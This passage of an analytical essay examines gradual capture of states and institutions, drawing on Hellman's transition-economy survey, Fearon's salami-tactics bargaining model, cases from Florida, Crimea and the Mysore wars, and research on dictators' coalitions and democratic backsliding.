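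The difference between the two groups of countries is the survey's most important result for gradual capture. After adjusting for such things as country, size, sector and innovation, Hellman and colleagues estimated a captor's extra sales growth, in percentage points, as

−23.2 + 119.9*c*,

where *c* is the proportion of firms in the country that felt the effects of capture. Capture breaks even when *c* is about 0.19. In Hungary, where *c* was 0.07, the formula gives a captor about 15 points less growth than a similar firm that did not pay. In Russia, where *c* was 0.32, it gives about 15 points more. Both coefficients are imprecise, so the break-even point is only a rough guide, but capture seems to have paid only where it was already widespread.

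One reason is that captors made honest business harder for everyone else. In high-capture countries, where property was becoming less secure for most firms, captors were more than five times as likely as other firms to report that theirs had become more secure, according to Hellman and Kaufmann. Officials who sell protection have little reason to provide it free to everyone, and firms with insecure property were more likely to turn to capture. Each captor therefore gave other firms a reason to do the same. The captors' influence can grow collectively in this way, as bribery for favourable rules spreads through an economy, even while they compete with one another and none of them controls the state.

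Capture hurt the rest of the economy. Hellman and colleagues estimated that it reduced growth across the enterprise sector by about ten percentage points over three years. Average sales growth was 11 per cent in high-capture countries, even with the captors' own gains included, and 21 per cent in the others. The two groups of countries differed in many other ways, so capture may not explain the whole gap.

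### Which came first, the growth or the bribes?

A firm may buy influence because it is growing and has money to spend. Officials may also single out growing firms and demand payment from them. In either case, the growth would come first, and the payments found in the survey would be a result of it.

Hellman and colleagues replied that if growth produced both capture and influence, many firms should have had both, but only 21 of the 343 firms with either did. The captors' advantage also remained after adjusting for innovation and market power, two likely causes of fast growth. Finally, the estimates barely changed when they replaced each firm's reported capture with the amount predicted from its founding date and from how insecure its property had been three years earlier. Recent growth can't change a founding date, so the link between predicted capture and growth is harder to blame on reverse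 causation.

The last test is valid only if a firm's age and early insecurity affect its growth solely through its dealings with the state. Young firms often grow fast for reasons unconnected with officials, and adjusting for whether a firm is new may not fully remove this effect. The test also relies on managers remembering in 1999 how insecure they had felt in 1996. And if officials preyed on growing firms mainly in the most corrupt countries, the survey would show much the same pattern. Capture probably helped some firms grow, but a single round of interviews cannot establish by how much.

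Reverse causation would not by itself rule out compounding, because growth could pay for influence that brings more growth. In the same survey, large firms were more likely than small ones to engage in capture, which fits the idea that resources help to buy rules. The captors' forecasts, however, suggest that their gains were not compounding. In high-capture countries, they expected sales to grow by 30 per cent over the next three years, while other firms expected 27 per cent. If the captors were right, their growth advantage would soon almost disappear.

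Later research on political connections is also mixed. Fiebelkorn (2019), in *State Capture Analysis*, reviewed studies from many countries, most of which report large benefits. Connected firms tend to have higher output and take a disproportionate share of their sector's profits, partly through cheap loans, tax privileges and barriers against new competitors. Several studies also find that connected firms are less productive and that rivals in the same sector create fewer jobs. Studies cited by U4 (2014), an anti-corruption research centre, found a wider gap in returns between connected and unconnected firms where corruption was high, which agrees with the 1999 survey.

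*The Costs of Political Influence* (2011) reports that influential firms in its surveys had slower sales growth and lower productivity than others, and that they appeared to benefit politicians in return through employment and tax revenue. In the 1999 survey, by contrast, influential firms had grown about twice as fast as the rest. The results may differ because the surveys covered different countries or identified influence in different ways. Politicians who demand a large enough return for their favours could keep *k* below 1, because the firm would have little left to spend on its next gain.

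### Winners who stop the next reform

In the political half of the loop, wealth brings further control over the rules. *Winners Take All* (Hellman, 1998) examines this process in the same region in the early 1990s. Many economists at the time expected living standards to fall before they rose under reform, a pattern known as the J-curve. They feared that the unemployed and other losers would vote reform out before its benefits arrived, so they advised governments to insulate themselves from voters.

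Hellman found that the more serious opposition to reform came from people who had already gained from it. Where a government freed foreign trade before domestic prices, managers of state enterprises could buy subsidised oil at home and sell it abroad at world prices. Others took state credits intended for production and lent them at high interest. These profits depended on reform being incomplete. The early winners had welcomed the first reforms and did not want to reverse them, but they fought later ones that would have let in competitors or ended the subsidies. Hellman called the result a partial reform equilibrium.

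Unlike in the race for posts between A and B, the winners did not need new gains. They only needed a veto over the next reform, which their profits could pay for.

The figures fit the argument. By 1994, output had fallen to 83 per cent of its 1989 level in the countries with the most advanced reforms, to 65 and 57 per cent in the two groups with intermediate reforms, and to 72 per cent in the slowest reformers. Inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose by 18 per cent among the advanced reformers and by 43 and 53 per cent in the intermediate groups. In Russia, the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points. Hellman did not present the link between partial reform and inequality as causal, and a weak state could have produced both.

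Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested the rival theories on 25 post-communist countries, using inflation and economic growth to judge the success of reform. High unemployment did not make reform fail, and democracies did at least as well as other regimes. Both results count against the J-curve theory. But Slantchev could not measure the winners' influence, which works through private contacts and loopholes, so the test did not show that winners were to blame. Hellman's theory also implies that short-lived governments should reform more, but in democracies a government's stability made no difference. Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee (2000), in *Political Economy of Stalled Reforms*, agreed that powerful vested interests were opposing further reform in some of these countries, but thought that reform could still continue.

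Some of those who profited from reform wanted more than a veto. The political scientist Frye argues that such winners had strong reasons to ally with the president and push for a stronger executive. He finds that presidential powers grew most in post-communist countries where wealth had changed hands quickly and the party system was fragmented. In Egypt, Ahmed Ezz, a steel magnate who sat in parliament, controlled about 65 per cent of the domestic steel market. Fiebelkorn recounts accusations that he had acquired the largest public steel company at an artificially low price, lobbied for higher tariffs on foreign steel and encouraged parliament to pass a weakened antimonopoly law. If the accusations were true, a public asset gave him market power, and his political position helped him protect it from foreign competitors and regulators.

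Close ties between business and government do not always develop this way. In South Korea in the 1960s, the president faced few institutional controls, officials took large private gains, and industrial policies were much like those later used in the Middle East. Fiebelkorn cites research that attributes South Korea's different path to changes in how the state dealt with industry. For example, new public boards ended a monopoly over information, which made it harder for any one group to use what it knew to gain further privileges.

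## Small concessions that weaken the power to refuse the next one

If a ministry lets a contractor nominate one of its five auditors, it has only four auditors of its own when the contractor asks to nominate a second. The first concession helps the contractor and also weakens the ministry's ability to refuse the next request. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that a party in the ministry's position can have good reason to grant such a request, and then each later one, even when both sides can see where the requests lead.

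Fearon's main example is two states dividing territory, because land can support soldiers who help win more land. He suggested that a dictator and an opposition, or parties negotiating an electoral system, could face the same problem. Below, the captor is the side that makes demands and the defender is the side that answers them.

### The largest demand that avoids a fight

The two sides share a resource of size 1. The captor holds a share *x* and the defender holds the rest. In each period the captor announces a new division, and the defender either yields or fights. If the defender yields, both sides enjoy their new shares for that period, and the captor makes another demand in the next. If the defender fights, the winner takes the whole resource permanently. The captor's chance of winning depends on the share it held before its latest demand, because it has not yet had time to use the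 new gain. It can use that gain by the next period, so a defender who yields now is less likely to win a later fight.

Three numbers determine what happens. Patience, *δ*, is the value of a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. At *δ* = 0.9, holding the whole resource for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The defender's cost of fighting is *c*, in the same units. The slope, *b*, measures how strongly resources affect the odds. The captor's chance of winning a fight is

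*p* = ½ + *b*(*x* − ½),

except that it cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. At *b* = 1 the captor's chance equals its share. At *b* = 1.5, each 0.10 of the resource that changes hands moves the odds by 15 percentage points.

Suppose that *δ* = 0.9, *c* = 1, *b* = 1 and the captor holds 0.35. A defender who fights at once has a 65 per cent chance of winning a resource worth 10, at a cost of 1, so it expects 5.5. If the captor demands 0.36 and the defender yields, the defender keeps 0.64 this period and can still fight in the next, with a 64 per cent chance of winning. That fight would be worth 5.4 then, or 4.86 now, so yielding is also worth 5.5 and the defender gains nothing by fighting at once. If the captor demanded 0.37, yielding would be worth only 5.4 and the defender would fight. The captor therefore demands 0.36 and gets it. The same calculation gives 0.37 in the next period, and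 after 65 periods the defender has nothing left.

The defender makes no mistake at any point. If the captor had left it alone, its share of 0.65 would have been worth 6.5. It would have lost 1 by fighting, and it loses the same amount by yielding all the way, spread over 65 periods. The captor gains that amount in slices.

Foresight makes the defender tougher. Fearon compared this case, in which the resource affects the odds, with one in which it doesn't. If the resource has no effect, the captor demands 0.45 immediately and the defender agrees, but the captor can never get any more. If it does affect the odds, the captor needs ten periods to reach 0.45 because the defender resists larger demands, but the captor keeps gaining after that.

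### When the slices stop

For other values of the slope, the captor's share follows the path

*x*(*t*) = *A* + *B*·*x*(*t* − 1), where *B* = *b* / (1 − *δ* + *δb*).

*A* is a constant that depends on the same three numbers. Unless *b* is exactly 1, there is a resting point at which the captor's share stays the same from one period to the next:

½ + *c*(1 − *δ*) / (1 − *b*).

When *b* is below 1, *B* is also below 1, and the captor's share moves closer to the resting point each period. When *b* is above 1, *B* is too, and the share moves away from the resting point, which becomes a threshold between winning and losing. Throughout the table, *δ* is 0.9 and *c* is 1.

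| *b* | Starting share | First change | After 20 periods | After 50 periods | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | +0.032 | 0.65 | 0.70 | The captor's gains stop at 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.35 | +0.010 | 0.55 | 0.85 | The captor has everything after 65 periods |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | +0.002 | 0.40 | 0.57 | The captor has everything after 71 periods |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.002 | 0.20 | 0.10 | The captor is left with 0.10 |

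At *b* = 1.5 the threshold is 0.30. A captor that starts at 0.35 makes very small gains at first, but they grow as its odds of winning a fight improve. A captor that starts at 0.25 is so weak that the defender would rather fight than accept the existing division. The captor has to give ground to avoid a fight, which weakens it further. It keeps the last 0.10 only because so small a share is not worth fighting over.

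At *b* = 0.5, each concession changes the odds of winning a fight too little for the captor to keep gaining more. Once the captor holds 0.70 of the resource, the defender has only 0.30 but would still win a fight 40 per cent of the time, so it refuses to give up more. A captor that started with 0.90 would have to hand some back.

The captor's early progress is a poor guide to the outcome. Its first gain is about eighteen times larger at *b* = 0.5, where it never wins completely, than at *b* = 1.5, where it does. With a shallow slope, a captor holding 0.35 of the resource would win a fight 42.5 per cent of the time, so it starts with less than its strength could win and quickly makes up the difference. Someone who watched only the first few periods would rank the three cases in the wrong order. As in the race for posts between two factions, the outcome depends on how much each gain adds to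 the chance of the next.

The outcome also depends on who can make demands. At *b* = 1, the captor wins only because it can make the defender a take-it-or-leave-it offer every time, and Fearon notes that other bargaining rules could produce almost any result. At other slopes, his conclusions hold under a wider range of bargaining rules, as long as either side can choose to fight in any period. If the slope is steep and the sides start out unequal enough, the weaker side is eliminated or nearly eliminated, while a shallow slope usually leads to a rough balance.

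Between those extremes, the rules still matter. If a fight would also cost the captor 1, then at *b* = 1.5 neither side would start one over any division between 0.30 and 0.70. Fearon conjectured that such divisions would last if every change required both sides' consent. A captor with 0.35 would then stay at 0.35 instead of taking everything. This is a reason for an institution to keep an existing arrangement until both parties agree to replace it.

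### Gains that cannot be sliced

Slicing works when a small gain only slightly changes the odds of winning a fight. Taking a mountain pass changes them a lot, because whoever holds it can attack the land beyond far more easily. Suppose the captor holds 0.40 of the land, right up to the pass, and would win a fight 55 per cent of the time. Any further gain includes the pass and raises that chance to 75 per cent. Patience is still 0.9, and each side loses 1 by fighting.

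The defender expects 3.5 if it fights now. If it gives up the pass and almost nothing else, it keeps about 0.60 for one period and then faces a much stronger opponent, for a total of only about 1.95, so it refuses. The captor expects 4.5 from a fight and only 4 from keeping its present share forever, so it makes a demand it knows the defender will reject. Both sides would have preferred a permanent equal split, worth 5 to each, but the captor cannot credibly promise to stop at half once it holds the pass.

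Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, corrected one part of this argument. Fearon had found that even a tiny jump in the odds of winning could cause a war if both sides were patient enough, because he treated war as a one-off loss, which hardly matters to someone who cares greatly about the distant future. Powell assumed instead that war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, and found that the jump then has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). If a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, only a jump of 25 percentage points or more is sure to provoke one. Small jumps are therefore unlikely to provoke the resistance that would stop a captor.

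The fifth seat on a board of nine gives a majority, so a defender who let four seats go one at a time has good reason to fight for the next. Bengal may be a historical example. Its nawabs had tolerated the misuse of trading passes for decades, but Siraj-ud-daula attacked Calcutta after the East India Company also built fortifications without permission. He had other grievances, so the fortifications may not have been decisive, but they would have made every later dispute harder for him to win.

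A captor does better if it can split a decisive gain into smaller ones. It might ask for an observer on the board, then for a right to speak, and only later for a vote.

### Rules with unclear edges

In Fearon's model, the defender always knows exactly what the captor has taken, but salami tactics can also exploit doubt about whether the captor has taken anything. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, describes a child whose parent tells him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. He starts to wade, first at the same depth and then a little deeper, arguing that his depth averages out because he keeps coming back. Soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

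Most commitments to resist don't clearly cover minor violations. Nobody can define them in complete detail, and no government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A challenger can therefore trespass slightly and see what happens. If the defender objects, the challenger can call the trespass an accident or blame a subordinate. If not, the challenger repeats it on a larger scale and soon treats it as an established right. For example, a minister's aide might telephone a judge to ask when a case will be heard. If the judge complains, the aide can claim the call was only to check the timetable. If she doesn't, the aide may call again to discuss the verdict.

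The two kinds of slicing need different remedies. A clear rule against any contact between ministers' offices and judges would help the judge by making the first call an obvious breach. It would help Fearon's defender much less, because the defender already sees each loss clearly and still finds it too small to fight over.

Schelling thought that salami tactics could fail. He wrote that the Soviet Union kept adding to its presence in Cuba without realising that American tolerance had a limit. He suggested that a defender who cannot draw a precise line might gain from a reputation for occasionally reacting when it doesn't have to, just as a few randomly placed booby traps can partly substitute for a complete fence. That may suit a government facing a rival state, but a court or regulator that punished people unpredictably would damage its claim to be fair, so institutions can use this defence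 only sparingly.

### Florida, Georgia and Ukraine

Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, set out when such a strategy should appeal to a state. He defined it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, changes that one side makes without the other's consent and then leaves it to accept or reverse. His defender weighs the cost of retaliating, *r*, against what retaliation might save. Let *v* be the chance of reversing the change, *i* the influence lost so far and *f* the further losses that the defender fears. It should accept the change when

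*r* > *v*(*i* + *f*).

Suppose the defender has lost 10, fears losing another 20, and has a 30 per cent chance of reversing the change by retaliating. Retaliation would save 9 on average (30 per cent of the combined 30), which is less than the 12 the defender would lose by retaliating. At a 50 per cent chance it would save 15 on average, so the defender should retaliate.

Maass derived five conditions that favour the aggressor: retaliating would hurt the defender, the change is hard to reverse, the change is easy to make, the defender has little fear of further losses, and the aggressor expects further gains. The last two can both hold only if the defender underestimates the aggressor's ambitions, so the aggressor has reason to present each change as the last. Fearon's captor gains nothing from this deception, because both sides know what will follow.

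Maass found all five conditions in the American annexation of Florida from Spain. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage revolt in West Florida. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the area. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In the east, another agent gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized a border town and Amelia Island. Madison disavowed the agent but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots return the land. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than a thousand men to fight the Seminoles, a Native American people, and took every remaining Spanish fort but one. President James Monroe said that Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain signed Florida over to the United States in 1819.

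Spain was too weak to retaliate. It was losing its South American colonies, and the European powers had agreed not to give it military help. The Americans also eased its fears of further losses by accepting a fixed border with Spanish Mexico and giving up their claim to Texas. Six years later, the United States asked newly independent Mexico to move that border.

Florida fits Maass's conditions better than it fits Fearon's model. Capturing Baton Rouge added little to American military strength, and Spain was weak mainly because of a civil war at home and revolutions elsewhere. But the early seizures helped justify the later ones. American agents had caused some of the disorder in Florida, and Monroe argued that Spain had lost its jurisdiction because it could no longer keep order there.

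Russia followed a similar course two centuries later. It gave passports to people in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two separatist regions of Georgia, then fought a five-day war in 2008 to detach them. Its soldiers later moved border fences forward at night. In 2014 troops in unmarked uniforms took over Crimea while President Vladimir Putin described them as local self-defence groups. Ukraine's interim government told its forces there not to resist, partly because it feared giving Russia a pretext for a larger invasion.

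Putin probably expected sanctions over Crimea. Maass explains this with a second version of the model, in which an aggressor knows it will be punished but goes ahead because the gain outweighs the penalty and the defender is unlikely to reverse the gain. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion, and Russia still held Crimea. But Ukraine was still able to refuse more after its losses in 2014. When Russia invaded the whole country in 2022, Ukraine fought back much harder than it had in Crimea.

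Maass chose these cases because they closely matched the situation he was modelling, so they illustrate his five conditions but do not test them. A fair test would also include aggressors who tried slicing and failed, and the political scientist Dan Altman's data come closer to this. The Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, summarising his study of 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, reports that seizing a small area and then trying to avoid war has become the main form of conquest. Altman (2020), in *Evolution of territorial conquest after 1945*, found that challengers increasingly chose places with few people and no garrison. Even so, miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945, and real defenders fight over small slices much more often than the defender in Fearon's model does.

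### From territory to institutions

In Fearon's model, a war settles everything, but an official who resists a captor by demanding an audit, suing, going to the press or calling a vote can usually try again after losing. Fearon reported very similar results from a version in which a war produces a new division and bargaining continues, so this assumption may matter less than it seems. The cost of fighting matters more. In the example with *b* = 1.5, halving the defender's cost from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40, so a captor that starts at 0.35 would lose ground instead of taking everything. An easy way to object early, such as a quick appeal to an independent court, can therefore change the outcome without making the defender any stronger.

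Officials may also care less about the future than their institutions should. Someone who will leave office in two years bears little of the damage that a concession does after that. At *b* = 1, reducing patience from 0.9 to 0.8 makes each slice four times as large. Fearon gave both sides the same patience, and his conclusion that they never fight over a smoothly divisible resource depends on this. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that they may fight if one side values the future more than the other and the odds of winning respond strongly enough to what each side holds. The danger of a fight is greatest when the side gaining strength is less patient, because it will not give up enough now to satisfy a rival worried about the years ahead.

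Defenders seldom fully know a captor's aims, but making concessions can help them learn more. On Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany partly because they did not know how much would satisfy Hitler. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly confident that no concession it could accept would be enough, and it went to war over Poland. The concessions had strengthened Germany while also giving Britain evidence of its aims. A patient captor in an institution also risks revealing its aims, since a run of small gains is harder to explain away than any one of them, but this evidence is useful only while the defender can still act on it.

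No higher authority enforces promises between states, but parties within a country can often go to court. If a judge will hold a contractor to a limit of one auditor, the ministry can grant that one without fearing a request for more. This protection lasts only while the contractor has no influence over the judge.

Chadefaux also proposed a remedy that does not need a judge. The two sides can bargain over the sources of power, as the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy did when they agreed to limit their navies in 1922. In his model, war never occurs if the side that is growing stronger can give up some of its future power separately from the benefits it wants. A ministry could apply this by giving a company a contract but no say in who awards the next one. The separation is difficult when the benefit is money, because the company can spend its profits on influence.

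The assumption that each side acts as one fits institutions worst. Powell describes a faction that takes its country into a war that a united country would avoid, because victory would help the faction stay in power. In an institution the opposite may be more common, when a director gives away the whole organisation's powers in return for a promotion. The defender's side may also consist of many people and bodies with different interests. The term "salami tactics" goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of how he had beaten his rivals. According to Maass, he had persuaded them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, rather than to make small concessions, and he compared this to cutting slices of salami.

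## Why those under threat often fail to combine

A captor too weak to defeat all its rivals together may still defeat them one at a time, with help from some of them. Suppose the captor has strength 4 and its three rivals, X, Y and Z, have 2 each. X helps the captor defeat Y, and the two split Y's strength equally. Then they do the same to Z.

| | Captor | X | Y | Z | Captor against all the others |
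|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 against 6 |
| After Y's defeat | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 against 5 |
| After Z's defeat | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 against 4 |

X has doubled its strength and is now two thirds as strong as the captor, up from half. But at the start X had two possible allies, and it has helped to destroy both. If the stronger side always wins, X will fall next.

Refusing the captor's offer is dangerous for X, because the captor can make the same offer to Y or Z and attack X first. If the three rivals instead defeated the captor and shared its strength, each would have about 3.3, but any two of them could then turn on the third. Let *q* be the chance that the captor will leave X alone once Y and Z are gone, and *r* the chance that Y and Z will leave X alone after a joint victory. If X loses everything when it is betrayed, helping the captor is worth 4*q* and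 joining the coalition is worth 3.3*r*. X therefore does better by helping the captor if it trusts both sides equally, and even with perfect foresight it will join the coalition only if it trusts Y and Z noticeably more than it trusts the captor.

### The alliance against Mysore

In the 1780s four powers dominated India: the East India Company, the Marathas, Mysore under Tipu Sultan, and Hyderabad under its ruler, the Nizam. In 1783 the French commander Bussy wondered whether France could unite the other three against the English. According to Gandhi's *Modern South India*, the three were not interested in allying with one another. In 1790 the Marathas and the Nizam joined the Company in the Third Mysore War and helped it take half of Tipu's territory.

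Historians have usually attributed such choices to a failure to see that the Company was a long-term threat. Older accounts also blamed quarrels among Maratha chiefs, or treacherous deals that Europeans struck with their enemies' bankers and courtiers. Roy doubts that Indian rulers were innocent victims of such deals, since all the ancient Indian manuals of statecraft permit unprincipled intrigue.

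Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, examined the negotiations before the war and concluded that the Company's allies were acting strategically. Pitt's India Act, which the British Parliament passed in 1784, limited the Company's scope for unprovoked aggression. Oak and Swamy argue that the Act changed the Company's behaviour and made its promises more credible. In the four-player example, the Act raised *q*, because an ally could expect the Company to find it harder to attack without provocation once the war was over. In an earlier paper, *Commitment and Conquest*, they pointed out that the Company's military strength could by itself have driven Indian rulers into a coalition against it. They argued that this did not happen because those rulers found the Company's commitments more credible than one another's.

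According to *From 1787 to 1792*, a chapter in a history of the Marathas by the former Company officer Grant Duff, Nana Fadnavis offered the Company a defensive alliance late in 1787. Nana, the Peshwa's chief minister, believed that Tipu was about to invade Maratha territory. The governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, thought the offer essential to the safety of British India, but he declined because the law barred him from accepting until Tipu committed an open act of hostility.

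The Nizam knew that he was the weakest of the four powers and that he would lose his independence without a firm ally. He feared the Marathas most. In 1789 he sent one envoy to the Company and another to Tipu. Tipu asked for a marriage between their families, the Nizam refused, and the talks ended, leaving the Company as his remaining option.

On 29 December 1789 Tipu attacked Travancore, a southern state allied with the Company, and failed to take it. By the following summer the Company, the Marathas and the Nizam had signed a treaty. They agreed to divide their conquests equally, except for anything the English took before the others entered the war, and to defend one another if Tipu attacked again after the peace.

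The allies' conduct during the war supports Oak and Swamy. The Marathas let Tipu's envoys stay at their capital until August 1790, hoping that he would pay them to remain neutral. In 1791 the Nizam and the Maratha general Hari Pant agreed to keep to the treaty only so far as it would humble Tipu without destroying his power. Rulers who saw no danger in the Company would have had less reason to preserve Mysore. When Tipu gave up half his territory in 1792, each ally received land yielding about 4 million rupees a year. The Company had a claim to a larger share because it had taken the field first, but it waived that claim.

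The Company's earlier record was worse. It signed a defensive alliance with Mysore in 1769 but sent no help when the Marathas invaded two years later, according to EBSCO's *Mysore Wars*. The contrast fits the argument about the Act, though two episodes are too few to show that the Act caused the change.

Cornwallis also found ways around the law. In 1789 he promised the Nizam troops on request, in a letter he declared as binding as a treaty. The Nizam could not use them against the Company's allies, but the letter's list of those allies left out Tipu. Tipu took the letter for an offensive alliance against him, and even Grant Duff thought it more objectionable than an open defensive pact. According to Hasan's *History of Tipu Sultan*, Cornwallis had already tried to form a coalition against Tipu in October 1787. The Act should have reassured the Indian rulers less if they knew how loosely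 it bound him.

The Nizam's fear of the Marathas and Nana's fear of Tipu might have been enough to bring both men to the Company's side without any Act. In a 2010 version of *Commitment and Conquest*, Oak and Swamy accept that military strength and mutual distrust among Indian rulers were correct but incomplete explanations, and they call the Company's credibility imperfect.

The Marathas' gamble in helping the Company against Mysore in 1790 may have been reasonable, even though it ended badly. The Company destroyed Mysore in 1799 and had broken up the Maratha Confederacy by 1819, as Thompson relates in *The Making of the Indian Princes*. The Marathas had helped to weaken the only other Indian power that might have fought beside them, but in 1790 they could not know how later governors-general would treat the limits that Parliament had set.

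### Allies who cannot be sure what they are seeing

The people best able to stop someone from capturing a state often work for him. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who governs with a coalition of powerful allies, such as generals and party bosses. The dictator can use his position to take power from them, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup.

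The allies' threat of a coup is weak because they see the dictator's actions only imperfectly. If he dismisses a general, they may not know whether he is removing a rival or replacing an incompetent officer. A coup is dangerous and may fail, so the allies will not stage one at every suspicious sign. Each time he takes more power and goes unpunished, he becomes harder to remove. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can still credibly threaten a coup, and established once they no longer can.

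A simplified example shows how much the allies' information matters. Suppose a dictator needs four successful power grabs to become unassailable, and his allies have a 30 per cent chance of detecting and defeating each one. His chance of getting through all four is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. If the allies' chance of stopping each grab doubles to 60 per cent, his chance of success falls to 0.4⁴, or less than 3 per cent, about a ninth of what it was.

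On this account, most ambitious dictators should fall early, while their allies can still act, and the few who survive should be hard to dislodge. Svolik's later book, *The politics of authoritarian rule*, finds that insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and that the risk of a coup fell the longer a dictator had been in office. The model predicts this falling risk, but it would also appear if some dictators lasted longer because they were unusually able or popular from the start, even if none of them gained power in office. Data on tenure alone cannot separate the two explanations.

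Even allies who see the threat clearly may fail to act. Everyone in the coalition benefits if someone stops the dictator, but whoever moves first risks prison or death. In a large coalition, each member can hope that another will take the risk.

### Voters who see the step and accept it

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, asked how an elected government can cause a catastrophe step by step without its victims resisting in time. In their model, an incumbent takes every opportunity to make itself harder to vote out. The outcome depends on how citizens compare the incumbent with the challenger.

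Suppose each step reduces voters' chance of being able to remove the incumbent later by 10 percentage points, which they regard as a loss of 2 units. If they value the incumbent's policies 5 units more than the challenger's, they will re-elect it even though they dislike the step. If the difference is only 1 unit, they will vote it out for taking the step, so an incumbent that wants to stay in office will not take it. If they prefer the challenger by 10 units, they will vote the incumbent out whatever it does, so it has nothing to lose by taking the step, which may be its only way to keep power.

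In an early version of their paper, Luo and Przeworski called the first of these routes to backsliding "populism" and the last "polarization". Democracy is safest in between, where neither politician is very attractive or very unattractive to citizens. Even there, citizens have to let a more appealing incumbent gain some security in office.

The two models imply different remedies. Svolik's allies would resist sooner if they had better information. Luo and Przeworski's voters may understand what is happening and consent anyway, so more information would change their minds only if it made the incumbent less appealing or the loss seem more serious. Their model also implies that the most effective resistance may be invisible, because a credible threat of defeat stops the incumbent from taking the step.

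In 2010, Türkiye's government put 26 constitutional amendments to a referendum as a single package. Most of them strengthened rights, but several made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes how defenders of democracy divided. Some judged each amendment separately, decided that the good outweighed the bad and voted yes under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Others saw the package as part of a pattern and opposed it, and some of them called for a boycott or a general strike. A third group distrusted the government but voted yes anyway, because they thought a defeat would make it more authoritarian. The first group needed better evidence of what the government intended, but the third already saw the danger and disagreed with the package's opponents about how to respond.

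Somer and McCoy trace such splits to uncertainty about whether a government is changing policy or the political system itself. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, reached a similar conclusion from sixteen cases, in which the gradual pace of abuses divided and disoriented oppositions.

Case studies cannot show how the same people would have reacted to the same steps in a different order. *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025) tested the effect of order in an experiment with 4,234 American adults. Respondents read about an imaginary governor who shared their policy views and, unless they were independents, their party. In three of the four groups, the governor took six undemocratic steps, three months apart. The mildest barred election officials from accepting money from non-profit organisations, and the most serious was a proposal to abolish the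 bipartisan election commission. After each step, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

| | Worst step first | Mildest step first |
|---|---|---|
| Would remove the governor after one step | 52% | 30% |
| Would remove the governor by the second step | 68% | 46% |
| Never voted to remove the governor | 18–19% | 18–19% |

Working up from the mildest step delayed resistance but did not prevent it. In the fourth group, the governor took controversial decisions that broke no democratic principle, and 40 per cent of respondents never voted for removal, so most people could evidently tell such decisions from undemocratic ones. A mixed order of steps protected the governor about as well as a gradual increase, so a captor may not need a careful plan to benefit from delay.

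The delay was harmless in the experiment because the governor's early steps left the recall election intact. A real captor can use the extra time to take over the body that runs the election. The experiment also named no challenger, so respondents did not have to choose between the governor and someone they liked less. Because that choice is central to Luo and Przeworski's model, the high rates of removal do not refute it.

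### What has brought opponents together

People who would join a large resistance may stay at home if they expect to be alone. A public threshold can help because everyone sees when the captor crosses it, and everyone knows that the others have seen it too.

Tipu's attack on Travancore led his neighbours to combine against him. Cornwallis could not join an alliance before an open act of hostility, and the three powers went two years after Nana's first offer without a joint treaty. They settled a preliminary agreement exactly three months after the attack. The alliance formed in time to stop Tipu, although it also strengthened the Company. If he had put pressure on Travancore in smaller ways, he might have kept his neighbours apart for longer.

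Shared information can also help people act together where no clear threshold exists. In August 1974 President Richard Nixon released a recording of himself approving a plan to obstruct the investigation of the Watergate burglary. Ten Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee had opposed impeaching him until then. All ten now said they would support it, and Nixon resigned within days. The tape persuaded each of them, and each could see from it that the others could no longer defend the president.

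A watchdog's warning is weaker evidence than a president's own words. Citizens who hear an accusation must judge whether the accuser is honest as well as whether the accusation is true, according to research summarised in the University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*. In Thailand, an anti-corruption body charged Thaksin Shinawatra, who became prime minister in 2001, with concealing assets. He said it was an innocent mistake, accused the body of political opportunism, and kept his office.

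Regular meetings can give a ruler's allies shared information even when there is no scandal. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that dictators sometimes accept parties, councils or parliaments, even though these may constrain them, because they make the regime more stable. In *Ruling the Ruling Coalition*, Luo and Rozenas likewise find that a leader runs a low risk of removal when governing through a cabinet or parliament, where the allies all have the same information. For example, allies who can find out why a general lost his post have less reason to stage a coup over a false alarm.

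Sometimes opponents unite only after a shock. In March 2025, Democrats in the US Congress were divided over whether to force a government shutdown in protest at the Trump administration's conduct, and their Senate leader chose to avoid one. In late January 2026, after immigration officers killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, the party united in threatening a partial shutdown. Somer and McCoy attribute the change to a growing belief among politicians and their supporters that the administration threatened democracy itself.

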